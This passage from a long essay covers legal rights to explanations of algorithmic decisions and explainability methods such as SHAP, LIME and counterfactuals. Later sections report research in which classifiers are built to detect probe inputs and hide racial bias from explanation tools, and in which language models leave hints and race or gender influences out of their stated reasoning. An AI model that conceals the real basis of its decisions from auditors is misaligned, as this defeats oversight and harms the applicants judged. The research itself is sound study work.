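Article 15(1)(h) is of limited use to Susan's applicants because it concerns automated decisions, and Susan formally makes the decisions herself. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act does not have this restriction. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including tools for hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

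The GDPR does not clearly require an account of the system's *role* in a decision, and giving one could be awkward. Susan's employer might have to admit that the tool ranked 250 people and that she read the applications of the first twenty. The preamble complicates this slightly by referring to decisions based "mainly" on a system's output, a word the article itself does not use. An employer whose recruiters actually weigh the ranking against other evidence may argue that it owes no explanation.

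On its wording, the Digital Omnibus, a regulation amending the EU AI Act, does not delay the right to an explanation in Article 86. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, days before most duties for high-risk systems would have begun. It postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponed duties are in Chapter III of the Act, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, among the remedies, so it keeps the general starting date of 2 August 2026.

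A company could reply that Chapter III also contains Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, and that until Article 6 applies there are no high-risk systems to explain. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers to systems listed in Annex III, and that this list exists regardless of when other duties begin. The applicant's reading seems slightly better, but relying on it before a court has ruled would be risky. Even if it is right, the applicant faces a practical obstacle. The duty in Article 26(11) to tell people that a high-risk system is involved is postponed until December 2027, so for sixteen months people may have a right to an explanation without anyone having to tell them that such a system was used. The duties to keep logs and to supply users with proper instructions are also postponed.

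### Specific reasons in US credit law

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required American creditors that refuse an application to state the specific, principal reasons. Regulation B explicitly states that citing internal policy or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score is insufficient. If the same rule applied to hiring, a recruiter who told an applicant only "your score was red" would violate it.

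The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, gives its official interpretation of the rule in *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must accurately describe the factors that the creditor actually considered or scored. The creditor must disclose a factor such as the age of the applicant's car even if its connection with repaying loans is obscure, but doesn't have to say how or why the factor counted. For example, the notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. The explanation must therefore be faithful to the decision but doesn't have to justify it, so the applicant learns what the decision was based on but has to guess whether anyone thinks it was a good reason.

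Faithfulness turns out to leave some choice even with an ordinary points table that anyone could read. The interpretation allows a lender to pick out the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Suppose a woman scored 10 points for length of residence and 12 for credit history. People who only just passed averaged 22 and 18, so she was 12 points short on residence and 6 on history. All applicants averaged 20 and 25, which puts her 10 short on residence and 13 on history. Her main failing is residence by one method and credit history by the other. Both methods are lawful and neither is false. (The interpretation suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help, so a factor can drop off a longer list altogether.)

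The interpretation is stricter about matching the reasons to how the decision was made. If a loan officer decided, the reasons must be factors she actually reviewed. If the applicant failed at the scoring stage, they must be factors in the score. If the score fell in a borderline range and an officer then refused the loan, they must come from both the score and her review. An officer therefore can't respond to a bad score by searching the file for a more respectable reason that played no part in the refusal and giving that to the applicant.

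The CFPB published two circulars applying these rules to complex models. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2022), Circular 2022-03 stated that a creditor cannot excuse itself by saying that its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand". The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with lenders who tick the closest reason on the bureau's sample form. If an algorithm rejects an applicant because of her profession, a notice citing "insufficient projected income" would probably be unlawful, even if the lender believes that the profession matters because of income. A lender that cuts a customer's limit because of where he shops would probably have to say more than "purchasing history".

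The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* reports that the bureau described the mass withdrawal as not necessarily final. The practical effect on lenders' duties is smaller than it sounds, because the 2023 circular itself disclaimed any power to impose legal requirements, and the statute, Regulation B and the official interpretation all remain, with no exception for opaque models. Lenders have lost a clear warning of how the federal regulator would read them.

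A later change may matter more to borrowers. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes three amendments that took effect on 21 July 2026. None of them changes the duty to give reasons, but one removes the "effects test", which let a borrower challenge a practice that fell more heavily on a protected group, whatever the lender intended. A borrower can still learn that her length of residence led to her rejection, but she can no longer use Regulation B to challenge that criterion for its unequal effect.

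States are adding their own duties. From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado must disclose that they use AI in decisions affecting customers, show people all the data the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). That would help someone like Carmen Arroyo, whose son lost a flat over a record nobody could inspect. But people can learn even less about what determined the decision from a list of data than from a list of principal reasons.

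### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based *solely* on automated processing if the effects are legal or similarly significant. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still state their case, contest the result and have a human intervene.

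Because the rule covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a company may try to avoid it by having an employee click the button. A variant of this tactic came before the CJEU in the SCHUFA case of 2023. A German woman had been unable to get a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave the bank a poor score for her. SCHUFA told her roughly how its scores worked but kept the weights secret, and it argued that the bank had made the decision. The bank did not know how the score was calculated. If the Court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, the woman could not have demanded an explanation from either of them.

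The Court closed the gap by treating a score as an automated decision in itself when a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding to make, carry out or end a contract. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* quotes this test. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. With CK's phone contract, too, a credit agency produced the score and another company acted on it.

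This test measures influence, and it gives odd results as a test of ownership. A loan officer who knew SCHUFA's weights, shared the values behind them and therefore followed every score would own her refusals on most of the philosophical accounts, yet the score might still count as the decision. Another officer could approve every tenth bad risk on a whim, and her bank would look less dependent on the score even though she had no reasons for those approvals. Still, a court can establish influence from records. If a recruiter rejected every applicant with a red score, it matters little what she says she was thinking.

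### Human oversight in the AI Act

The AI Act addresses the same problem through system design. Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing a system must be able to understand its capabilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, and disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular case. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For the systems in Annex III, both articles now apply from 2 December 2027.

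Nearly all of these requirements concern what the overseer *can* do. Susan must be able to understand the tool's limitations and reject its ranking. Nobody has to check whether she does understand them, or whether she agrees that two years away from work should lower an applicant's score. The required understanding is also of the tool in general. It is useful for Susan to know that a ranking tool performs poorly on unusual careers, but she could know that and still not know why this applicant came 140th.

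Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a police list. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This works because a match is a factual claim that people can check by comparing two photographs. A second recruiter would have no similar way to verify that one applicant deserves an interview more than another.

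### Meaningful involvement in the UK

In UK law, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force in February 2026. They define a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. The government can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. For now, the working test is the ICO's, which requires the human to have real influence and the authority to change the outcome. British courts may take the CJEU's rulings since Brexit into account but are not bound by them.

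An organisation that fails the test has not necessarily broken the law. Under the new articles, British law allows solely automated decisions for most purposes, with tighter limits where the decision uses sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The organisation must tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. So the manager who glances at the red scores before rejecting them all may continue, provided that her employer offers these safeguards and does not pretend that a human is making the decisions.

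### Self-learning algorithms in France

The French Constitutional Council set a higher standard for public authorities. In June 2018 it upheld, on conditions, a law that allowed them to make individual decisions solely by algorithm. The authority must state in each decision that it was based on an algorithm, and must disclose the main features of how the algorithm works on request. If it cannot disclose them without revealing protected secrets, it may not use the algorithm alone. If someone appeals to the authority, it must reconsider the decision without relying solely on the algorithm.

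The Council added that the authority must understand and control the processing, and any changes to it, well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it worked in their case. The Council concluded that no authority may base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

Unlike Article 14, this requires somebody to actually understand the system. The authority must also understand it before using it, whereas a right to an explanation often arises only after the harm. But the Council's reasoning covers only systems that decide alone. A ministry could keep a self-revising model and have an official sign each result, and the outcome would then depend on how readily French courts accepted the signature as a human decision. It's also unclear how many systems the prohibition covers. Many learned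 models stay fixed between updates, and an authority might validate each update by testing its results without understanding what the model had learned. It's doubtful that this would amount to mastery, since the authority must explain individual cases in detail.

### A decision without a mental process

In December 2014 the Australian Taxation Office wrote to a Mr Pintarich, who owed it a lot of money. It offered to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000 and stated that this figure included interest. He borrowed the money and paid. The office then told him that he still owed interest, because the letter had been a mistake. An officer had typed some details into a template and a computer had generated the letter, which the officer had not read before it was sent.

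In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a majority of the Full Federal Court held that there had been no decision to waive the interest. A decision required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The letter expressed a conclusion, but the officer had never considered the question. Justice Kerr dissented, warning that the legal concept of a decision had to change as agencies automated more of their work. He thought it would undermine principles of administrative law if an agency could disown something that looked to the public exactly like its decision.

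The majority's test resembles a condition philosophers place on ownership, that a decision is yours only if you made up your mind. But here the test benefited the employer of the officer who hadn't made up his mind, and the taxpayer bore the cost, which seems the wrong way round. Attributability is distinct from accountability, and an institution should be accountable for the letters it sends whether or not they express anybody's judgment. The test is also undemanding, since the officer would presumably have satisfied it by reading the letter and thinking "fine", without understanding how the computer had arrived at its wording.

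### Scores that nobody could explain in US courts

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, and he was rated high risk. The judge mentioned this when sentencing him. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores because the company treated its method as a trade secret.

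In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's appeal against a sentence imposed with the help of COMPAS, a risk-scoring program. The court reasoned that he could check most of the answers and records that went into the program, even though he could not see how it weighed them. But it ruled that judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The score may not be the determining factor, and the judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Reports must also carry written warnings, for instance that the method is secret and that the scores describe groups of offenders and not the individual. Loomis's judge had said after sentencing that he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the court accepted this.

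Here the law does require a decision-maker to give reasons of his own, which goes some way towards making him answerable. A judge who complies can defend the sentence without mentioning the score, much as Buijsman proposes. But he has already seen the score, so he may be rationalizing, and the choice-blindness experiments give little reason to rely on his assurance that it made no difference, even if he is sincere. Justice Abrahamson agreed with the result, but she considered the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS a significant problem and thought trial judges should have to explain on the record how they had assessed the tool's relevance, strengths and weaknesses.

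Teachers had more success the following year in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), where a federal court held that their claim of unfair procedure could go to trial. The district used scores from a private company's secret model, much like the one in Washington, to dismiss teachers whose pupils made too little progress. It could not reproduce the scores and did not check them. It also would not promptly correct an error in one teacher's score, because doing so could change everyone else's. The court held that the claim could proceed because the teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were right. The company could keep its model secret, but if secret scores were incompatible with fair procedure, the remedy would be for the district to stop using them for such decisions. The parties settled before trial.

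The same court dismissed the teachers' argument that the scores were too irrational to use at all, because the Constitution lets governments use blunt tools. Loomis lost and the teachers won the point that mattered to them, mainly because the Wisconsin judge had other reasons for the sentence, while the Houston score could end a career almost by itself. Neither court required the official to understand the score. In Wisconsin it was enough that the judge could decide without it, and in Houston the problem was that the teachers it harmed could not check it.

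### What giving reasons does to the person who gives them

The law has long required officials to give reasons for their decisions. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) identifies four purposes of this requirement beyond informing the public. Giving reasons leads to better and fairer decisions, helps people exercise procedural rights such as a hearing or an appeal, and acknowledges the human agency of both parties. It also strengthens the decision-maker's authority, since people accept rules more readily when they can see grounds for them.

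Several of these work by affecting the person who has to give the reasons. An official who knows that she must write them will tend to slow down and to favour decisions she can give good reasons for, even if nobody asks to read them. She worries about her reputation and what a reviewing court will think. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer observed that a reason is also normally broader than the case at hand. Giving one therefore commits her to treating similar cases alike. Peters's regulative function is the same idea. Giving reasons also respects the official, because acting for reasons is part of exercising judgment. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that the practice is aimed primarily at restraining human discretion. Where the law excuses people from giving reasons, as it does jurors, it relies on another restraint, such as the need to persuade eleven other jurors.

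Little of this carries over to machines. Software does not take more care because someone may ask for an explanation, and it has no reputation among colleagues to protect. Its post-hoc explanations do not commit it to anything. They may not help much with appeals either, since many are charts that a layperson can't interpret, and a company in dispute with a customer has a motive to pick one that makes it look good. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues think machines perform only the fourth function well. Some experiments suggest that people comply more readily when a computer offers a justification, even an empty one, so explanations might give a system authority it hasn't earned.

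This argument is largely convincing about full automation, though the CJEU has since answered part of it in law by making the company responsible for putting the explanation into terms its customer can follow. The argument is weaker on how a duty to explain affects the people around a system. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues suspect that any such effect is small. But a lender that must print "age of automobile" on thousands of refusals, and answer the complaints, has a reason to ask whether it wants to use that factor. This puts pressure on whoever approves the model, the person who makes many of the value judgments.

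With decision support, a duty to provide reasons can still restrain the human who decides, but its effect depends on whose reasons the law requires. Most of the traditional effects of giving reasons could survive if Susan had to write a sentence of her own about each applicant she rejected. But if the software drafts the sentence and she approves it, she satisfies the duty without slowing down at all. US credit law permits something very similar for refusals at the scoring stage, where the notice must be accurate but no loan officer has to have thought about what is in it.

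### Understanding, endorsement and the power to override

When these rules require something of the decision-maker, they usually require her to have influence over the outcome or be able to change it. The rules that require understanding mostly require it of the organisation. None requires her to endorse the values in a system. *Loomis* comes closest to requiring that she be able to defend the decision as her own, by asking her to set the score aside.

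| Rule | Position in December 2026 | What it demands of the person or body that decides |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | In force | The organisation must be able to explain the procedure actually applied |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Not postponed on its wording, though a company could dispute this | The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | In force, without the two circulars | The lender must report the actual principal reasons, but not why they count |
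| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | A human must have real influence, or one of the exceptions must apply |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | From 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems | The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits and to override it |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | In force | Meaningful involvement, or safeguards in its place |
| French Constitutional Council, 2018 | In force for administrative decisions taken by algorithm alone | The authority must master the algorithm and be able to explain each case |
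| *Pintarich* | Australian appeal ruling | Someone must have reached a conclusion |
| *State v. Loomis* | Wisconsin ruling | The judge must give independent reasons for the sentence |
| Houston teachers | Preliminary ruling, then settlement | No understanding, but the teacher must be able to check the score |

Legislators have reasonable grounds for not requiring endorsement. An inspector can check whether a recruiter had authority to reject a ranking and how often she used it, but has no good way to find out what she sincerely values. A legal duty to agree with the software would also be perverse, because it would punish a recruiter who saw what was wrong with it.

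Nevertheless, a person's power to override an algorithm is weak evidence that the person is making the decisions. Suppose Susan has been trained, knows the tool's limitations and may reject any ranking, but has not rejected one in three years. Her employer could satisfy Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still, under the reasoning in SCHUFA, might have been making solely automated decisions throughout.

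## Tests of whether explanations report what the system relied on

European companies must describe the procedure they "actually applied", and American lenders must report the factors they actually scored. To comply, they need to be able to find out what those were. This is easy with a points table, but a company with an opaque system usually depends on a post-hoc method, whose explanation may not be faithful to what the system did. Susan needs a faithful explanation too, unless a sound justification is enough, as Muralidharan and Savulescu argue. She can't accept or reject the tool's weighting if the explanation describes a different one.

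### A score that anyone can calculate

Suppose Susan's tool used this formula, with a pass mark of 3:

score = 0.5 × years of experience + 2 × degree − 1 × years out of work

"Degree" is 1 for applicants with a degree and 0 for others. One applicant has four years' experience, a degree and two years out of work, so he scores 2 and fails. The average applicant scores 3.5. A feature attribution divides the 1.5-point gap among the features by multiplying his difference from the average on each feature by that feature's weight.

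| Feature | Applicant | Average | Weight | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of experience | 4 | 6 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Degree | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | +1 |
| Years out of work | 2 | 0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Score | 2 | 3.5 | | −1.5 |

He would get to 3 with either one year less out of work or two more years of experience. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations like these to help people understand decisions, contest them and alter future ones. The usual rule is to report the smallest change, which here is one year less out of work, but he can't make that change because those years are in the past.

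Both accounts are exactly right, but neither establishes whether time out of work should count. Together, the two counterfactuals show that the tool treats a year out of work as cancelling two years of experience, and Susan can judge whether she would weigh them the same way.

Like the reasons American lenders give, the attributions also depend on which average the applicant is compared with. Compared with successful applicants who all have degrees and average nine years' experience and half a year out of work, our applicant gets −2.5 for experience, 0 for his degree and −1.5 for time out, so experience becomes the factor that counts most against him. According to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), data in tables rarely have a neutral reference point, and the choice between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change the attributions.

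### Models that are not linear

In most learned models, the effect of one feature depends on others. For example, a tool might deduct 3 points from people who have both a long gap and no degree, and nothing from people with only one of these. The effect of the gap then depends on the order in which we change the features. If we start with a graduate who has no gap and add the gap first, the score stays the same, but if we remove the degree first, adding the gap lowers the score by 3 points. Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing out the gains in cooperative games, average each feature's effect over the two orders, giving −1.5 for each.

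For a model with d features, the value of feature j is

φ(j) = Σ [ s! (d − s − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of features that leaves out j, and s is the number of features in S. The term v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest come from a background sample of other people. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. So the formula gives the average change in v from adding j, taken over all orders. For a linear score, it reduces to the multiplication in the table.

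*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a popular method based on this idea, and proved that only one additive way of dividing up a prediction has a certain set of desirable properties. With 20 features, an exact calculation for each feature requires 524,288 sets of the other features, so general-purpose versions of SHAP use a sample of them.

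LIME, the other common method, builds a local approximation of the tool. It makes thousands of altered copies of the applicant's data, records the tool's output for each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results near the applicant. The weights in that formula are the explanation. They describe the formula rather than the tool, so, as *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) points out, users also need to know how closely the formula matches the tool around that case.

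Tools that reflect different value judgments can produce the same Shapley values, even when those are computed exactly. A second tool might always deduct 1.5 points for a long gap and 1.5 for having no degree. An applicant with both would get the same attributions from either tool. But the first tool deducts nothing for a graduate's long gap, while the second still deducts 1.5 points, and Susan might accept one policy and reject the other.

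Different models could give an applicant the same score. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation of that score informative if learning it narrows down how those models could treat some random sample of other people. They prove that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Its values depend only on the average output and on people who share at least one exact feature value with the applicant, and a deep enough tree can treat everybody else in any way. Counterfactuals are also uninformative about such trees, unless they are certain to be the smallest change.

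The proof assumes that features vary continuously, but a hiring tool uses many yes-or-no features that many applicants share. SHAP also becomes informative again if Susan knows that the tree has a limited depth. Günther and colleagues conjecture that useful explanations of this kind exist for every case only when the model is already simple. If so, these explanations are least useful for complex models, which most need explaining.

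### Faithfulness and disagreement

Nobody has a list of a learned model's true reasons to check an explanation against. Counterfactual explanations are the easiest to test, because anyone with access to the tool can enter the altered application and see whether the decision changes. To test attributions, researchers usually change the features that the explanation ranks highest and measure how much the output changes.

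The results vary with the data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports a faithfulness score on which random attributions get about 0 and a perfect ranking would get 1. SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71 for models that predict Californian house prices, but they scored 0.29 and 0.31 for models that predict wine quality from 11 correlated chemical measurements. Facts about job applicants, such as age, experience and seniority, also tend to be correlated.

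The tests can be hard to interpret. In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026), removing the three features that SHAP or LIME ranked highest shifted the predictions of XGBoost, a widely used tree-based model, almost exactly as much as removing 82 features. This could mean that the three features accounted for the whole prediction and the explanations were excellent, or that the test couldn't distinguish good explanations from bad ones. Removing a feature also means replacing its value with another, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the choice of replacement can change which explanation method scores best.

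Different methods often give different results for the same model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four benchmarks and found median correlations between rankings below 0.5. In the credit-risk system examined in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but home ownership ranked first under LIME and eleventh under SHAP. This does not necessarily mean that either method is unfaithful, since they may measure different things, for instance against different baselines. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends ruling this out before calling the difference a real disagreement, which a recruiter who sees only one bar chart cannot do.

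SHAP can rank features differently when it is rerun on the same model and the same case. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran it five times per case, with a new background sample of 100 people each time. For a neural network trained on data about borrowers, the top feature differed in 42.9% of the comparisons between runs. On two smaller datasets, the top feature stayed the same about 96% of the time. The numerical changes were tiny in all cases, so the likely cause is that several features had nearly equal values and small shifts reordered them. The reordering matters little to someone who can see on the full chart that the bars are close, but it matters a lot to a borrower who receives only the top three reasons. Compressing the background sample made the runs agree, but often on a different top three from the one produced with the full data.

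Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, made a different comparison, between models that give the same answer. Across 24 datasets and 93,510 comparisons, 35.4% of the pairs had clearly different SHAP rankings, with a correlation below 0.5. For defendants whom two models both rated high-risk, XGBoost relied most on prior convictions and logistic regression, a weighted sum, relied most on age. (The gap between tree-based and linear models was much smaller when LIME produced the explanations, so some of it may come from SHAP.)

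Thackshanaramana describes this as a lottery for the defendant, who hears one reason or the other depending on which model a practitioner chose. But both explanations could be faithful, because two models can reach the same answer in different ways. A judge who thinks people should not stay in prison for being young has a good reason to prefer the first model, even if both models give the same answer in every case tested. Accuracy figures would not show her this difference between the models.

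### Innocent explanations for biased models

A vendor may prefer an explanation that hides what its tool does. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built racist classifiers, including one on the data behind COMPAS, and got both explanation methods to produce innocuous explanations of them.

The trick works because both methods rely on artificial cases. LIME alters features independently, and SHAP combines some of the applicant's values with somebody else's, as *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes. Many of the resulting applicants are implausible, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years' experience. A vendor can therefore train its tool to recognise artificial applicants and judge them by something harmless, while using race to judge real ones. The explanation then accurately describes the harmless rule, which the tool never applies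 to real applicants.

Explanations can mislead even without fraud. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Pliatsika and colleagues (2025) found that routine choices, such as grouping ages into bands or encoding race in a particular way, change how important those features appear. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that when race is correlated with postcode, an attribution method may divide the credit between them according to that correlation rather than what drives the output. A low importance score for race is therefore weak evidence that a tool treats people equally. Susan's employer would do better to compare results across groups, as Krishnan recommended for finding discrimination.

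### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, goes further and argues that developers should build interpretable models from the start when decisions can seriously harm people, because explaining opaque ones is likely to perpetuate bad practice. A post-hoc explanation that matched a system in every case would make the system itself unnecessary. An explanation that doesn't match is wrong in some cases, and the user can't tell which. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that the field developed around low-stakes tasks such as recognising handwriting and placing advertisements, and that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model.

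Interpretable models seem to be modestly less accurate than opaque ones on data in tables. In Thackshanaramana's experiments, with default settings, logistic regression was right 79.2% of the time on average and XGBoost 82.7%. Logistic regression therefore made 35 more mistakes in every 1,000 decisions, which a hospital might reasonably think too many.

More elaborate readable models come closer to matching opaque ones. The interpretable neural network in *XNNTab* (2025) matched XGBoost on some datasets and fell slightly below it on others. On the 55 datasets in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026), three interpretable versions of a model averaged 82.8% to 82.9%, against 83.3% for the best opaque version. Users of those interpretable versions can see how much each past case contributed to the prediction, but a neural network still determines which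 cases count as similar. Susan would learn that the tool rejected an applicant because he resembled three people who did badly, but not how he resembled them.

Readable models may also help their users less than Rudin hopes. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of policy problems by Andrew Bell and colleagues, who found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but also that interpretable models were not inherently more explainable. Recruiters can inspect a formula with 60 terms, but few could say what it favours. Someone also has to turn each CV into the columns the formula needs, and many hiring tools now avoid that step by giving the text to a language model.

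### What language models leave out of their reasoning

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, which looks like the account of reasons that Susan wants. Researchers test whether this reasoning is faithful by changing something in the input, then checking whether the answer changes and whether the reasoning mentions what they changed.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered first without help and then with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believed that answer was correct. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the wrong answer. The model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. The rate was 79.4% for hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the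 answer key, 53.9% for hints citing the professor, and 35.5% for hints stating that the model had chosen that answer before. A second method of classifying the same cases put the overall rate at 82.6%, so the figures depend partly on the method used.

Users often see only the final answer, not the working before it. Young's rougher keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the working but only 28.6% of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 similar cases. Models acknowledged the hint only in the working in 55.4% of these cases and did not acknowledge it at all in 11.8%.

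*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes that reasoning is unfaithful just because it doesn't mention the hint. A model may also mention a hint that had no influence on it. This is a fair objection to using these rates as a general measure of faithfulness, but a decision-maker still needs to know about an omitted factor if she would reject it.

Experiments on hiring have found that a model's explanation can omit factors that influenced its decision. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) told language models to screen real CVs without discriminating, and varied the signals of race and gender. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet's interview rate was 10 to 11% higher for Black and for female candidates. Changing these signals flipped the decision for 63 CVs, and the model's reasoning never mentioned race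 or gender in those cases.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for factors like these. A language model suggested factors that might affect a decision, and software produced pairs of applications that differed only in one such factor. A factor counted as an unstated bias if it shifted the decisions significantly but was cited in the reasoning in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision flipped. All seven 2025 models tested had at least one such bias in hiring, lending or university admissions, which usually shifted decisions by 2 to 6 percentage points. In one pair of loan applications, a sentence about the applicant's religion changed the result. The model called the same debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem in one case and said good credit outweighed it in the other.

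A shift of a few points means most decisions would have been the same either way, so the stated reasons may often be accurate, though incomplete. The omitted factor changes the outcome in close cases, where a recruiter is also most likely to want advice. The models' explanations did include many other influences. Grok 4.1 Fast's often mentioned applicants' likely ethnicity, and in admissions they sometimes counted diversity in applicants' favour. Susan could see that this had been considered, even if she disagreed with it.

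She can't guess the direction of a hidden bias either. The unstated racial and gender biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found all favoured women and minorities. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested models on anonymised CVs in Singapore. The models inferred ethnicity from languages and gender from hobbies, and favoured CVs that suggested the applicant was a Chinese or Caucasian man. Asking the models for explanations may have made the bias worse.

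### What each kind of explanation reveals about a tool's values

These explanations differ in how much of a tool's weighting they let Susan see.

| Explanation | What she can learn | What she can't learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Roughly what raised or lowered this score, compared with a chosen baseline | Whether the tool would weigh the same feature in the same way for someone else |
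| Counterfactual | One change that would reverse the result and, from two together, a trade-off | What else the tool takes into account |
| Similar past cases | Whose records influenced the prediction | Why the tool treats them as similar |
| A short formula or points table | Every weight and every trade-off | Why anyone thought those weights were right |
| A language model's reasoning | Considerations that she may want to accept or reject | Whether something unmentioned changed the answer |

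Only the short formula gives Susan enough to endorse the tool's values as a whole. With an opaque tool, she can endorse or reject the particular weightings she discovers, and the most dependable way to discover them is to submit pairs of applications that differ in one respect, as Arcuschin and colleagues did. She would not have to trust anyone's account of the tool, as long as it treated her test applications like real ones. But this method finds only the effects somebody thinks to look for, and detecting small effects takes many pairs. Arcuschin and colleagues used between 766 and 2,500 applications to test each factor, and Susan has 250.

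## Experiments on explanations, trust and decision quality

Few recruiters have time to test a tool with pairs of made-up applications. Most will read, at most, the explanation beside the ranking before they decide. Researchers have run many experiments on whether such explanations improve decisions, but mostly with people who are not recruiters and on simpler cases than Susan's.

### Comparing advice with and without explanations

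In the usual experiment, people judge a series of cases for which the researchers know the correct answer, such as whether a student passed a course. Some people judge alone, some also see a system's advice, and some see the advice with an explanation. To find out what the explanation adds, researchers have to compare the last two groups. If they compare explained advice only with no advice, they can't tell whether the explanation or the advice made the difference.

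Researchers often ask participants for each answer twice, before and after showing them the advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow advice at the right times and found that 20 used this procedure. The first answer lets researchers distinguish people who changed their minds because of the advice from people who already agreed with it. But the procedure also makes the experiment less like Susan's job, because she sees the ranking before she forms a view of any applicant.

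Some experiments involve professionals. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes one in which intensive-care doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. Each doctor treated some patients with no help, some with information from other doctors, some with a system's recommendation, and some with a recommendation plus the features that mattered most to it. Including information from other doctors is sensible because people may follow advice from any source. But in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or paid online workers, and in seven the researchers only simulated the system.

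### Trust, reliance and accuracy

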